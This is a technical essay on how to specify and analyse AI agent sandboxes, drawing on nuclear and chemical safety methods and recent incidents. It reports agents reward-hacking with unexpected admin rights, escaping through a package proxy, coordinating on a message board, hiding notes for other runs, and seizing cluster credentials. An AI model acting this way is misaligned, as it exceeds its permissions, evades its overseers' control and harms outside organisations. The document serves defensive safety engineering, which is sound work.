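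Incentive is the hardest load to specify, because training can change it even if the sandbox stays the same. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to create a post with a particular update time, on a site that offered no way to set the time. The agent searched its environment, found that its browser had full administrator rights, used them to change the time, and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the model that drove the Hugging Face attack and found that this kind of probing had increased as training went on. Designers therefore have to build a training sandbox for the model that exists at the end of training, which is the version they know least about.

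The effect of safeguards is easier to measure. After the incident, OpenAI ran experiments on how readily a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. A commercial product's system prompt (its standing instructions) and surrounding software could cut this tendency to less than a hundredth of its level under the lighter set-up that OpenAI uses for research models. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. If they hold up, millions of uneventful hours in a product are weak evidence of how much the same model will strain a test sandbox.

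### What repeated attempts do to a small probability

Let *p* be the chance that one run gets out. If runs are independent, the chance that none of *N* runs gets out is (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

With *p* = 1 in 100,000 and *N* = 100,000, this comes to 63%. When *p* is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−*pN*), so only the product of *p* and *N* matters. Keeping the total chance to 1% over 100,000 runs requires a *p* of about 1 in 10 million.

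Developers do work with numbers this large. If each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched had come from a sandboxed run, even a *p* of one in a billion per run would have given a 38% chance of at least one escape.

The probability *p* is the product of the chance that a run tries to get out and the chance that a try succeeds. Incentive and missing safeguards mostly raise the first chance, skill and coordination mostly raise the second, and duration raises both. If safeguards made tries a hundred times rarer and changed nothing else, the 63% above would fall to about 1%. Strengthening the barrier so that tries succeeded a hundred times less often would have the same effect.

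Real runs are not independent, partly because they share a design, and the formula can be wrong in either direction. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the sandbox has a certain flaw, and each run has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the flaw if it exists. On average, a run still has a 1 in 100,000 chance of escaping. But over 100,000 runs, the chance of any escape is only about 0.1%, and if the flaw exists, about 1,000 runs escape. The expected number of escapes is one, the same as if the runs were independent. A developer that mainly wants to avoid any incident would prefer the shared flaw, while one that could cope with a single escape but not a thousand at once would prefer independent runs.

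Communication between agents has the opposite effect. Once one agent posts a working escape method where others can read it, each reader's chance of escaping may rise from almost zero to almost 100%. Agents at OpenAI also posted partial results, which makes the first escape more likely too, because no single agent has to find every step.

The formula shows why a tiny probability per run is not reassuring. Forecasting with it would require an estimate of how the runs depend on one another, which nobody has published.

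### How load depends on the task

OpenAI's data on ExploitGym give the best available picture of where load comes from. In its internal evaluations, no model had produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, despite many attempts. OpenAI found that these 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Per task, agents discussed them at about 47 times the rate of the other 700, calculated as (93 ÷ 198) ÷ (7 ÷ 700). If the percentages count distinct tasks, agents discussed at most about 15 of the other 700.

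The likely explanation is that an agent with a solvable task often solves it and stops, while an agent with a broken task keeps going until it runs out of time or permitted things to try. For the design basis, this means that the same model can put a light or heavy load on the same sandbox, depending on whether the task contains a mistake.

Some of the 198 unsolved tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. METR points out that it is not always easy to tell whether a given vulnerability can be exploited. A developer that wants to know the most a model can do needs tasks that no earlier model has solved. It would therefore be more practical to keep the unsolved tasks as a separate class with a higher assumed load, and to run them in a stronger sandbox or for a shorter time, than to remove them.

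Load also rose when models could work for longer. OpenAI gave agents different budgets of reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model generates while it works on a problem, some far larger than its products allow. Agents with larger budgets were more likely to probe their sandbox and eventually join the message board. The developer sets the budget, so unlike skill or incentive, it can go into the specification as a hard limit, but a lower limit also prevents the developer from seeing what the model could have done with more time.

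These findings come from a retrospective analysis by the developer, OpenAI, which had access to millions of runs that no outsider could review. Such an analysis can establish what is in the records and which things occurred together, but it is much weaker evidence about causes. The figure of 47 compares how often tasks came up in discussion, not how often agents tried to escape, and some tasks may have come up more because their agents ran for longer or recruited others with the same task. OpenAI also knew what it was looking for by then, and it chose which training runs to report on.

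An experiment could separate these explanations, for example by giving one model the same budget on a working task and on a broken copy of it. Outside checks would also help. METR found the same link to impossible tasks when it read the transcripts itself, but it did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent researchers to conduct or at least review investigations into the most serious incidents. These investigations would include how training and deployment conditions gave rise to the behaviour.

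### Specifying an intelligent adversary

Nuclear security has had to specify adversaries that can think, and it does so with a design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Design-basis threat (DBT)* defines this as a description of the "type, composition, and capabilities of an adversary" that a security system must protect against. The adversary may be an insider or an outsider, according to IAEA's *Design Basis Threat (DBT)*. A newer guide, IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), also includes the adversary's intentions.

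NRC's *Threat Assessment* explains that the commission defines two such threats, one for sabotage and one for the theft of nuclear material. The distinction makes sense because only a thief has to get out again. It also applies to sandboxes, where blocking outgoing traffic does a lot to stop an agent from sending data away but nothing to stop it from deleting the files of other runs.

A design basis threat also limits what an operator must protect against. IAEA's *Design Basis Threat* describes it as a way to make protection effective without overdesigning it. The state sets the threat and is responsible for anything beyond it. American nuclear plant operators, for instance, do not have to design their plants against an attack by an enemy country. An AI developer decides for itself what its sandbox must withstand, and no second party is responsible for handling anything greater.

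The nearest equivalent in AI security comes from the research organisation RAND, which interviewed 32 experts about how to stop the theft of model weights and sorted attackers into five categories of operational capacity (RAND, 2024). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reuses the categories for a different asset, the techniques and know-how behind AI systems.

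| Category | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateur | One, with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| 2. Professional, opportunistic | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own tools, no access |
| 3. Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure, or an insider's access |
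| 4. Leading cyber institution | 100, from various professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources |
| 5. Top-priority state operation | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

Five security levels match the five categories of attacker, so a system at level 3 can probably stop an attacker in category 3. The claim is weaker at level 5, where a system only "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations. To decide which protections belong at which level, experts rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each category. Each rating describes a single operation, and RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher over many attempts.

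The strength of this scheme as a model for a design basis is that it ties each level of protection to people, time, money and access, so two organisations can disagree about a number instead of about the word "secure". But it measures how hard it is for someone to get in and steal the weights, while a sandbox has to contain something that is already inside and running code.

The closest match is the insider in category 3. At level 3, RAND advises designers to assume that attackers have unexpected access or abilities, perhaps because they have a zero-day or have spent more time studying the system than its developers did. But a large group of agents doesn't fit the table, because each category includes everything the lower ones can do, so people, time and money all rise together. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents worked together for about five days without state backing, which matches category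 5 in headcount but category 1 in time. A design basis for a sandbox should therefore set a separate limit for each load, such as headcount or time, instead of relying on a single scale.

Some of the protections don't carry over either. At level 4, RAND recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave, which works for weights because they are huge. At one megabyte per second, a terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to get out, but a 100-byte login credential takes a ten-thousandth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues face the same problem, since a valuable technique can leak in a short conversation. They rely mainly on compartmentalisation, where each person and system holds only part of the knowledge. This supports the invariant that no sandbox run can read what another has written.

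They also warn that AI systems can become a means of attack. A coding assistant with broad access might show people information they aren't authorized to see, and someone might tamper with training data so that a model leaks secrets when triggered. In these examples, a person benefits from the leak or has planned it. The scheme has no category for a model that starts searching on its own because its task is broken.

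### Fukushima and the conditions beyond the design basis

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan off from the electricity grid. The running reactors shut down and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. The plant's original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and by 2011 its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had raised the figure to about 6 metres. Less than an hour after the earthquake, a tsunami of roughly 14 to 15 metres reached the site, where the ground around four of the six reactors was 10 metres above sea level.

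The water disabled the seawater pumps that carried heat away, 12 of the 13 diesel generators, most of the switchboards, and the batteries at some reactors. A few of the disabled generators had stayed dry, but the water had reached the electrical equipment that connected them to the plant. Operators lost cooling and many of their instruments, and three reactor cores melted.

The plant had several sources of power that were independent in ordinary breakdowns, but they were all at the same height above the sea. A wave that stopped below ground level would have left the switchboards and batteries dry. Above that level, a small increase in the wave's height made the outcome much worse, which engineers call a cliff-edge effect.

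TEPCO also had a warning in 2008, when its engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres. The company asked for further study and had not strengthened the plant against such a wave by the time one came. The assumption had an owner, and a check had cast serious doubt on it, but nothing obliged the owner to act. This is why the register has a column for what happens when an assumption fails.

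One response is to raise the design basis. IAEA's *SSR 2/1 (Rev. 1)* (2024), a set of training slides on the agency's design standard for nuclear plants, shows an 18-metre embankment being built at Hamaoka, another Japanese plant. A higher wall is useful, but it doesn't address what happens when a wave comes over it.

The standard itself, SSR-2/1, also requires designers to consider design extension conditions, which IAEA's *Considerations for the Practical Application* defines as accident conditions that are outside the design basis accidents but still considered in the design process. For these, designers may use realistic estimates instead of the pessimistic ones required for design basis accidents, and the plant may suffer serious damage as long as the release of radioactive material stays within acceptable limits. IAEA revised the standard after Fukushima and now requires the equipment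 that is the last protection against a large or early release to have margins even for hazards more severe than those in the design basis.

A sandbox designer can do much the same by listing a few conditions the sandbox is not built to resist and stating what must still hold if they occur. For example, agents might gain complete control of the package server, or they might control the host machine. The designer could then require that the agents still cannot reach the internet or other machines, that the logs stay intact, and that staff can still shut everything down. Some damage is acceptable in these conditions, such as losing the evaluation's results or having to rebuild a cluster.

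OpenAI has moved in this direction with a new architecture designed for the possibility that any single workload, service or machine is compromised. Even if agents take over an entire cluster, OpenAI aims for "minimal, if any" paths outwards. This amounts to a design extension condition, although "minimal, if any" is too vague to test. Choosing such conditions is difficult because sandbox designers have less than a year of serious incidents to study, whereas nuclear engineers can study old tsunamis in the geological record.

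### What a proof can guarantee

Designers can prove that some parts of a sandbox meet their specifications, rather than only testing them. In 2009, developers of the small operating-system kernel seL4 completed a machine-checked proof that its C code behaves exactly as its formal specification describes. Later proofs covered how the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data. For a component that every program on the machine shares, this is a far stronger guarantee than years without a known break-in, because it covers every possible input, regardless of how skilled an attacker is or how many attempts they make.

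However, the proof holds only if the processor behaves as described, certain start-up and low-level code is correct, and attached devices do not write to memory without the kernel's control.

In January 2018, researchers disclosed two families of processor flaws, Meltdown and Spectre. To save time, modern processors predict which instructions will come next and carry them out early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but the work leaves traces in its cache, a small store of recently used data. A program could detect those traces by measuring how long memory takes to respond, and from them work out data it had no permission to see. This leak is related to the covert channels Lampson described in 1973, and it affected hardware used in most of the world's computers.

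The model behind the seL4 proofs did not include speculative execution or timing. The proofs remained correct, but a computer running seL4 on an affected processor could still leak data. The proofs' list of assumptions already included the one about the processor, so anyone compiling a register could have copied it. A check for that assumption would have been harder to write, because outsiders cannot inspect most of a commercial processor's design. In practice, the check amounts to following the manufacturer's security notices and having a plan for responding to them.

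A proof also covers only the component it is about. A proven kernel would not have had the flaw that agents at OpenAI used on 19 July, but the package server would still have relayed their requests.

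## Finding the ways a sandbox can fail

Safety engineers have several methods for predicting how a design could fail. These methods are easiest to compare on one reference design, so suppose a developer wants to test how well a model can write and run software. The model's code runs in a container inside a virtual machine. Because the code needs software libraries, the container is allowed to contact a package proxy. An outer firewall blocks all traffic to the internet except the proxy's. A monitor raises an alarm when it detects unusual traffic, and an engineer on call can stop the run.

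This setup looks strong on paper, since code that escapes the container must still get past a virtual machine and a firewall. It also resembles the one OpenAI had in July 2026, so the location of the weak spot won't surprise readers. It is harder to tell whether an engineer could have found that weak spot without an incident to learn from.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that any claim that an AI system is safe must rest on this kind of analysis. They say researchers who write safety arguments for AI tend to rely on pre-release tests that found no problems. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions its engineers made throughout its development, not because the test planes didn't crash.

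### Going through the components

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the components of a design. For each one, they work out how it could stop doing its job, what would happen next, how anyone would notice, and what to do about it. They then score each failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often they expect it) and detection. The detection score is higher for failures that staff are more likely to miss, from 1 (almost certain to notice) to 10 (almost certain to miss). Engineers multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number, and usually start with the failure mode that has the highest. The scores in this example are invented.

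| Component | Failure mode | Effect | How staff would notice | Action | Severity × occurrence × detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | A flaw in shared software lets code out | The agent controls the virtual machine | Unexpected programs in the virtual machine | Patch quickly and remove spare privileges | 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 |
| Virtual machine | A flaw in a simulated device lets code out | The agent controls the host and every run on it | Host logs, if the agent has not altered them | Remove devices that no task needs | 9 × 2 × 7 = 126 |
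| Package proxy | An agent takes it over | The agent can use the proxy's internet connection | Traffic that matches no package request | Let the proxy reach only the registries it needs | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |
| Outer firewall | A rule permits more than its author meant | Code connects to the internet directly | An hourly test connection | Block everything by default | 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 |
| Monitor | Alarms go to a queue that nobody reads | A breach continues | Planned test alarms | Name a person for every shift | 7 × 5 × 6 = 210 |
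| Stop command | It ends the run but not the programs the run started | The agent's programs keep working | A search for leftover programs | Shut down the whole virtual machine | 8 × 3 × 6 = 144 |

The severity of a failure depends on the rest of the design. Rashidi describes a flaw, since patched, in runc, a program that many agent sandboxes use to run containers. The flaw could let a specially built container reach the host machine's files. In the reference design the host is itself a virtual machine, so the container row gets a 4 for severity. A developer who ran the same container directly on a physical server would have to give the row about a 9.

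The firewall row is about a mistake in a rule rather than a broken firewall, and such mistakes seem to be common. Rashidi cites a test in which researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that 69% to 99% were fragile, depending on the type of bypass they tried. Those lists block commands rather than network addresses, but any rule that names what is forbidden has the same weakness, so the action in the table is to block everything by default. None of the enforcement mechanisms in Rashidi's review deals with an error in the policy itself.

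Critics of FMEA mostly object to multiplying the scores. The scores are ranks, so their product has no clear meaning. If each step in the occurrence score stands for a tenfold increase in frequency, a rise from 2 to 4 makes the failure a hundred times more common, yet the product only doubles. Good scores in one column can also offset a terrible score in another. The firewall row comes to 54 and the container row to 80, although a bad firewall rule can put the agent straight onto the internet, while an agent that leaves the container is still inside the virtual machine. In 2019 the American and German car industries replaced the product with a lookup table that gives severity the most weight.

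For a sandbox, occurrence is probably the least trustworthy score. An engineer can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many similar pumps, but how often agents take over a package proxy depends on the model and on whether its task has a solution. A 4 for one model might be a 9 for the next. It seems better to keep the columns but not multiply the scores, and to deal with every row whose severity is 8 or more.

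Even then, each row covers a single failure with everything else working. Finding out which failures must happen together to cause something serious requires a different method.

### Combining the failures

A fault tree starts from one unwanted event, here "model code reaches the internet", and works backwards to the failures that could cause it. The engineer joins failures with an OR gate if any one of them would be enough, and with an AND gate if all of them have to happen. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), the first large-scale application of fault trees was the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident.

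The tree for the reference design has three branches under an OR gate. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each is the chance across all the runs in an evaluation.

| Route to the internet | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Open route | Someone has left a direct connection in place | 0.001 |
| Through the proxy | An agent takes over the proxy (0.02), and the firewall trusts the proxy's traffic (0.5) | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
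| Through the walls | The container (0.05), the virtual machine (0.01) and the firewall (0.1) all fail | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.00005 |

If the branches are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − (1 − 0.001)(1 − 0.01)(1 − 0.00005) ≈ 0.011.

About 90% of this comes through the proxy. The design lets the container talk to the proxy, so an agent can use the proxy without leaving its container. The container and the virtual machine therefore don't appear in that branch, however strong they are.

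Suppose the developer then tests a more capable model that has a 0.5 chance of taking over the proxy. The proxy branch rises to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which brings the total to about 0.25. Strengthening the container would barely reduce this total, because even a perfect container would remove only the last branch, which contributes 0.00005.

The 0.5 for the firewall's trust is the most useful estimate to check, because refining any of the others would make less difference. The firewall either lets the proxy's traffic go anywhere or it doesn't, and the estimate is 0.5 only because nobody has checked. An engineer could find out with one test connection from the proxy. The total would then be either about 0.021 or about 0.001 for the original model, and either about 0.5 or about 0.001 for the more capable one.

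An engineer can also analyze the tree without probabilities, by listing its minimal cut sets. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (2025) defines a cut set as a group of parts whose simultaneous failure guarantees that the system fails. A cut set is minimal if no smaller group within it would also guarantee failure. Here the minimal cut sets are the open route alone, the proxy takeover together with the firewall's trust, and the failure of all three walls. A set with one member is a warning whatever its probability, because that one failure is enough to defeat the sandbox. In large networks, finding every set can be difficult.

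Multiplying the probabilities along a branch assumes that the failures are independent. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models of AI risk make this assumption and that it can rarely be justified. They also point out that the number of pairs that might be dependent grows quickly, from 10 for five quantities to 45 for ten. The six quantities in this tree form 15 pairs. An AI system skilled enough to defeat the container is more likely than average to defeat the virtual machine too, so 0.00005 is probably too low. The probability could be as high as 0.01 if one weakness defeated all three walls.

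### Where the numbers could come from

*A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), an audit of 22 incidents and 102 safety evaluations, comes closest to providing real figures. In 19 of the incidents, the agents had open access to the internet from an environment that was meant to be isolated. These 19 include the case of OpenAI's package server, so they cover the proxy branch as well as the open route. We can't calculate a probability from them because nobody has counted the sandboxes where nothing went wrong, but they are a good reason to distrust a figure as low as 0.001 for an open route.

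To estimate the other figures, an engineer would need to know how often agents try something forbidden and how often the boundary lets them succeed. Incident reports describe the attempt that worked but seldom the ones that failed. Bouke found that only 11 of the 102 evaluations recorded and scored blocked attempts separately from successful ones. Such results vary a lot. In one study, agents attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, so the boundary stopped about half of them. In another, agents tried in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in 3.

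A single probability also hides how a run can end. Bouke treats each attempt by an agent as a moment at which it may escape (with probability *e*), finish its task, safely give up, or have a monitor stop it. If *h* is the combined chance of all these endings and none of the chances changes over time, the probability of an escape within *K* attempts is

(*e* ÷ *h*) × [1 − (1 − *h*)^*K*].

Suppose each attempt has a 0.001 chance of escape (*e*) and a 0.009 chance of ending the run in some other way, so that the total chance of ending (*h*) is 0.01. After 1,000 attempts, the chance that the agent has escaped is about 10%, and allowing more attempts barely changes it, because nearly every run has already ended. If the agent instead has an impossible task that it never abandons, and no monitor can stop it, the chance after 1,000 attempts is 63% and keeps rising towards certainty. The barriers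 are equally strong in both cases, so a fault tree for a sandbox needs to include how long the runs last and what ends them.

### The people and controls around the sandbox

An event tree works forward from a starting event to its possible outcomes, the reverse of a fault tree. Suppose the probability that an agent escapes through the proxy is 0.01. If the monitor raises an alarm in 80% of these breaches, and the engineer on call stops the run within an hour in half of those cases, then 40% of breaches end within the hour. The probability of a longer breach is therefore 0.006. These figures are invented too, and the 50% response rate is the hardest to defend because it depends on a person deciding what to do at night with incomplete information.

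System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas set out in a 2018 handbook, is a method for examining such decisions. It grew out of Leveson's view, summarised in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), that most accidents in complex, software-dependent systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than with a broken component.

The analysts begin by naming the losses they want to avoid and the states of the system that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and information running back up. In the reference design, the evaluation lead sets the rules, the network team controls the firewall and the proxy, and the engineer on call can stop a run. Logs and alarms carry information back up. For each command, the analysts consider what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it in the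 wrong situation or at the wrong time, or if it lasted too long or not long enough.

| Command | Not given | Given in the wrong situation | Given at the wrong time | Lasts too long or not long enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the run | The alarm sounds and the run continues | Stopping harmless runs teaches staff to ignore alarms | The agent has already left files on the proxy | The run resumes before anyone knows how the agent got out |
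| Allow an exception in the firewall | Staff find an unofficial way to get their work done | The exception covers more than the task needs | It takes effect before anyone has tested it | It stays in place after the task has ended |

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen. For example, a run might continue after an alarm because the engineer has seen twenty false alarms that week. She may believe that only the evaluation lead, who is asleep, can stop an expensive run. The alarm may identify the proxy but not which of a thousand runs is using it, so her only choice is to stop them all. She may even give the command to stop, but a program that the agent started elsewhere keeps running. In most of these cases every component works as its designers intended, so an FMEA would record little.

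The answers become requirements. For example, a run could pause automatically when an alarm sounds and resume only when a named person allows it. A slow decision would then waste computing time instead of prolonging a breach. The proxy could also record which run sent each request, so that the engineer can stop only the run responsible.

Commands can also fail after they are given. In Anthropic's January 2026 incident, a configuration error kept the model from aborting its task, and according to Bouke it tried to give up seven more times. A more cautious model would not have helped, because the surrounding software did not act on its requests. A team that had listed everyone and everything able to end a run, and tested each way of ending it, would have had a fair chance of finding the error.

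### What published analyses have found

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports that AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to find hazards, but no systematic method. Mylius applied STPA to other researchers' published safety-case sketch. In the sketch, a company lets a model of unknown trustworthiness run experiments on sensitive code, while other models and human auditors watch for attempts to steal the code.

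The analysis found weaknesses in the organisation as well as in the software. Commercial pressure could delay a shutdown, and security staff might lack the authority to insist on one. A reset of the model's memory might fail without anyone noticing, because nothing in the design checked that it had worked. The model might also carry information past a reset by hiding it in files that it had permission to write. The following year, agents at OpenAI left notes on the package server for other runs. In both cases, the designers assumed that an agent would use storage only for its task.

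This is decent evidence that STPA can find such problems, but not that it finds more than a good workshop would. Mylius explored four unsafe commands as illustrations, the original sketch was never presented as complete, and no second team analysed the same system without the method. The best evidence of STPA's practical value comes from outside AI, in a pilot study at Google that Mylius cites. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. According to Google's report, an analysis done at the outset would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

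*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) uses STPA to study a generic AI company, assembled from public documents, whose coding agent can change the company's own software. The analysis highlights that a stop command can arrive too late even when everyone does their job, because the decision procedure takes too long or the warning sits in a queue. In the public documents, a person looked at a flagged case roughly 30 minutes after the agent had finished. Tests of the model would not reveal this delay, because it comes from the company's procedures.

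An analysis using a related method for early design documents found that published safety frameworks give someone the authority to deploy a model internally before an audit is complete, but name nobody with the authority to pause or restrict it. Such a person may exist without appearing in public documents. A method for studying everyday work suggested that controls can also weaken gradually through sensible decisions. Staff grant exceptions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more work in the same number of hours. The controls weaken together because they are all under the same pressure. In the reference design, the firewall's list of exceptions is the obvious place to look for this weakening.

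Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 scenarios and a separate copy to group them into roughly 30 types. Such tools save a lot of work, but they can also fail. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to them and finds, for instance, that a tool might email a report that still contains validation errors, or that a tampered system description could steer the analysis. The second hazard would matter if the agent under study could edit the documents that describe its own sandbox.

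In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) offer prompts, arranged by the parts of a control loop, to help analysts find the causes of lost control. They stress that the whole system can become hazardous even if each AI component works exactly as its developers trained it to. So far the prompts cover a single simple loop and leave out systems with several agents, the case that mattered most at OpenAI.

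Fault trees and event trees are part of probabilistic risk assessment, in which engineers estimate how likely and how severe each path to harm is. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) turns this practice into a workbook for AI systems. Assessors review a system's capabilities and knowledge, what it has the means to affect, and where harm could occur, then trace paths between these in both directions to find hazards that a list of well-known dangers would miss. They estimate probabilities in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of exact figures, and record the assumptions behind them. In the reference design, 0.02 would become "between 1% and 10%", which better reflects the uncertainty in the estimate.

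Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, describe numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The models divide an attack into steps, and experts judge how an AI system's benchmark scores change the chance of success at each one. In these models, AI increased the risk across types of attack, sometimes by making new things possible and sometimes by letting attackers work faster or less skilled people take part. These effects call for different defences, but a benchmark score alone would not distinguish them.

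None of these analysts worked from inside a developer's actual sandbox, with its list of exceptions and staff rota. Developers could apply the methods to their own sandboxes, which would test the methods better than anything published so far.

### When the system searches for the failure

Failure rates describe parts that wear out, but an agent can search for a sandbox's weak points. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that these rates are not enough when "the system itself can discover and exploit previously unknown failure modes". They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

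Carlucci and colleagues set aside FMEA, fault trees and numerical estimates because, they argue, loss of control over AI offers no accepted way to divide the path to disaster into steps, no past catastrophe to learn from, and no mature measure of how inclined a model is to misbehave.

The fault tree for the reference design has no branch for name lookups, the weak point in OpenAI's September incident. Suppose the engineer tries to cover such omissions by adding a branch for "a route that nobody has listed" with a probability of 0.05. The total rises from 0.011 to about 0.06, but more than four-fifths of that is a guess, so no developer should approve a sandbox based on it.

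STPA avoids the probabilities but not the underlying difficulty, since analysts can examine only the commands and channels in their diagram. Seven of the incidents Bouke audited involved several agents, and in each one the agents communicated through something nobody had meant as a channel, such as a package repository or a disused public wiki. An analyst who drew the package server only as a source of packages would have missed that channel. The method for everyday work has a more basic limit, because it assumes nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

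Defenders of these methods reply that much of their value doesn't depend on the numbers. Jackson and colleagues say that building a risk model helps even before anyone puts figures in it, because the work exposes assumptions, missing evidence and bottlenecks. In the reference design, suppose a much better model has a 0.5 chance of defeating the container, a 0.2 chance of defeating the virtual machine and a 0.5 chance of taking over the proxy. The probability of the route through the walls rises to 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, but the proxy route is still more likely, at 0.25. The tree could also have shown an engineer that one test connection was missing, even if every probability in it was wrong by a factor of ten.

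The ranking changes once the developer acts on it. If the firewall stops trusting the proxy, escape through the container walls makes up about 90% of the remaining risk from the better model, and a stronger container becomes worthwhile. The developer therefore has to repeat the analysis after each repair and for each new model.

The reply seems partly right. These methods are good at finding barriers that an agent can bypass and checks that nobody makes, and those findings hold however intelligent the agent is. But the methods cannot show that the list of routes is complete. An engineer can at least keep the branch for unlisted routes in the tree, never set its probability to zero, and add a named branch whenever someone finds a new route.

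## Layering barriers so that they do not fail together

Defence in depth means arranging several successive barriers so that the failure of one does not defeat the whole. In the fault tree for the reference design, the probability that the container, the virtual machine and the firewall all fail together is only 5 in 100,000, because the tree multiplies their separate probabilities of failure. This multiplication is the main argument for defence in depth, but it works only if the barriers fail for different reasons.

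### Five levels of defence

The classic account is *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), usually known as INSAG-10, by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the IAEA. A power reactor has four physical barriers between its radioactive material and the public: the solid fuel, the metal tubes around it, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. INSAG-10 adds five levels of protection to keep those barriers intact and limit the harm if they break. Each level after the first is there in case the one before it fails.

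| Level | At a nuclear plant | In an AI sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prevent abnormal operation | Cautious design, good materials, trained staff | Few openings, patched software, tasks that have solutions |
| 2. Detect and control abnormal operation | Automatic controls correct a drifting temperature | A check catches an agent writing where it should only read, and pauses the run |
| 3. Control accidents within the design basis | Emergency cooling starts after a pipe breaks | A virtual machine and a firewall hold an agent that has left its container |
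| 4. Control severe conditions | Staff vent or flood a damaged reactor to save the containment building | Agents control a whole cluster, but its perimeter holds and staff can shut it down |
| 5. Limit the consequences outside | Evacuation, iodine tablets, limits on food | Developers warn affected organisations and cancel stolen credentials |

A developer who puts three containers inside one another has three barriers, but has strengthened only level 3.

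OpenAI had trouble at every level in July 2026. Unsolvable tasks and a shared credential weakened level 1, and staff did not act on early signs of the message board. At level 3, the outbound controls stopped an agent on 9 July until it used the exception for the package server. Level 4 hardly existed. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents that had taken over a cluster also obtained login tokens for the services that store the company's secrets and manage its cloud permissions. They used these tokens to create load balancers, which pass traffic from the internet to internal machines, and may have exposed part of the research environment. At level 5, Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reports that OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about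 unauthorised activity by its agents.

INSAG-10, published fifteen years before the tsunami at Fukushima, singles out fires, floods and earthquakes because any one of them could impair several levels of defence at once. Control of the cluster was the equivalent hazard in the sandbox on 19 July. The network boundary should have contained agents that took control of the cluster, but that control also gave them power over the boundary.

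### When a layer counts

In layer of protection analysis, which the Center for Chemical Process Safety set out in a 2001 book of that name, chemical engineers estimate how often one starting event happens and multiply this by the chance that each layer fails when needed. They count only layers that meet three conditions. The layer must be effective, meaning that it can stop this sequence of events in time on its own. It must be independent of the starting event and of every other layer they count. It must also be auditable, meaning that someone can test or inspect it to show that it performs as claimed. They treat any other layer as if it always failed.

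Take the package proxy in the reference design, and assume that agents take it over twice a year. The developer lists five layers: the container, the virtual machine, an instruction in the prompt to stay within the task, a firewall that lets the proxy reach only approved registries, and an engineer who answers alarms. The container and the virtual machine are not effective here, because the agent can reach the proxy without leaving either. An agent that has taken over the proxy has already ignored the prompt, so the instruction is not independent of the starting event. That leaves the firewall, which might fail 1 time in 100, and the engineer. Analysts rarely assume that a person answering an alarm fails less than 1 time in 10. The frequency of an escape is therefore

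2 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year,

or once in 500 years. Now suppose the proxy's administrator account can also edit the firewall's rules. The firewall is no longer independent, and the frequency rises to 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 a year, or once in five years, although the firewall works exactly as well as before.

The condition that a layer be auditable is also hard to meet. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two reviewers have not verified the fixes. Under the chemical engineers' rule, the monitoring could be credited only after someone had verified the fixes. Tests also have to cover the right events. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before July, but the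 agents combined flaws in the package server that nobody knew about.

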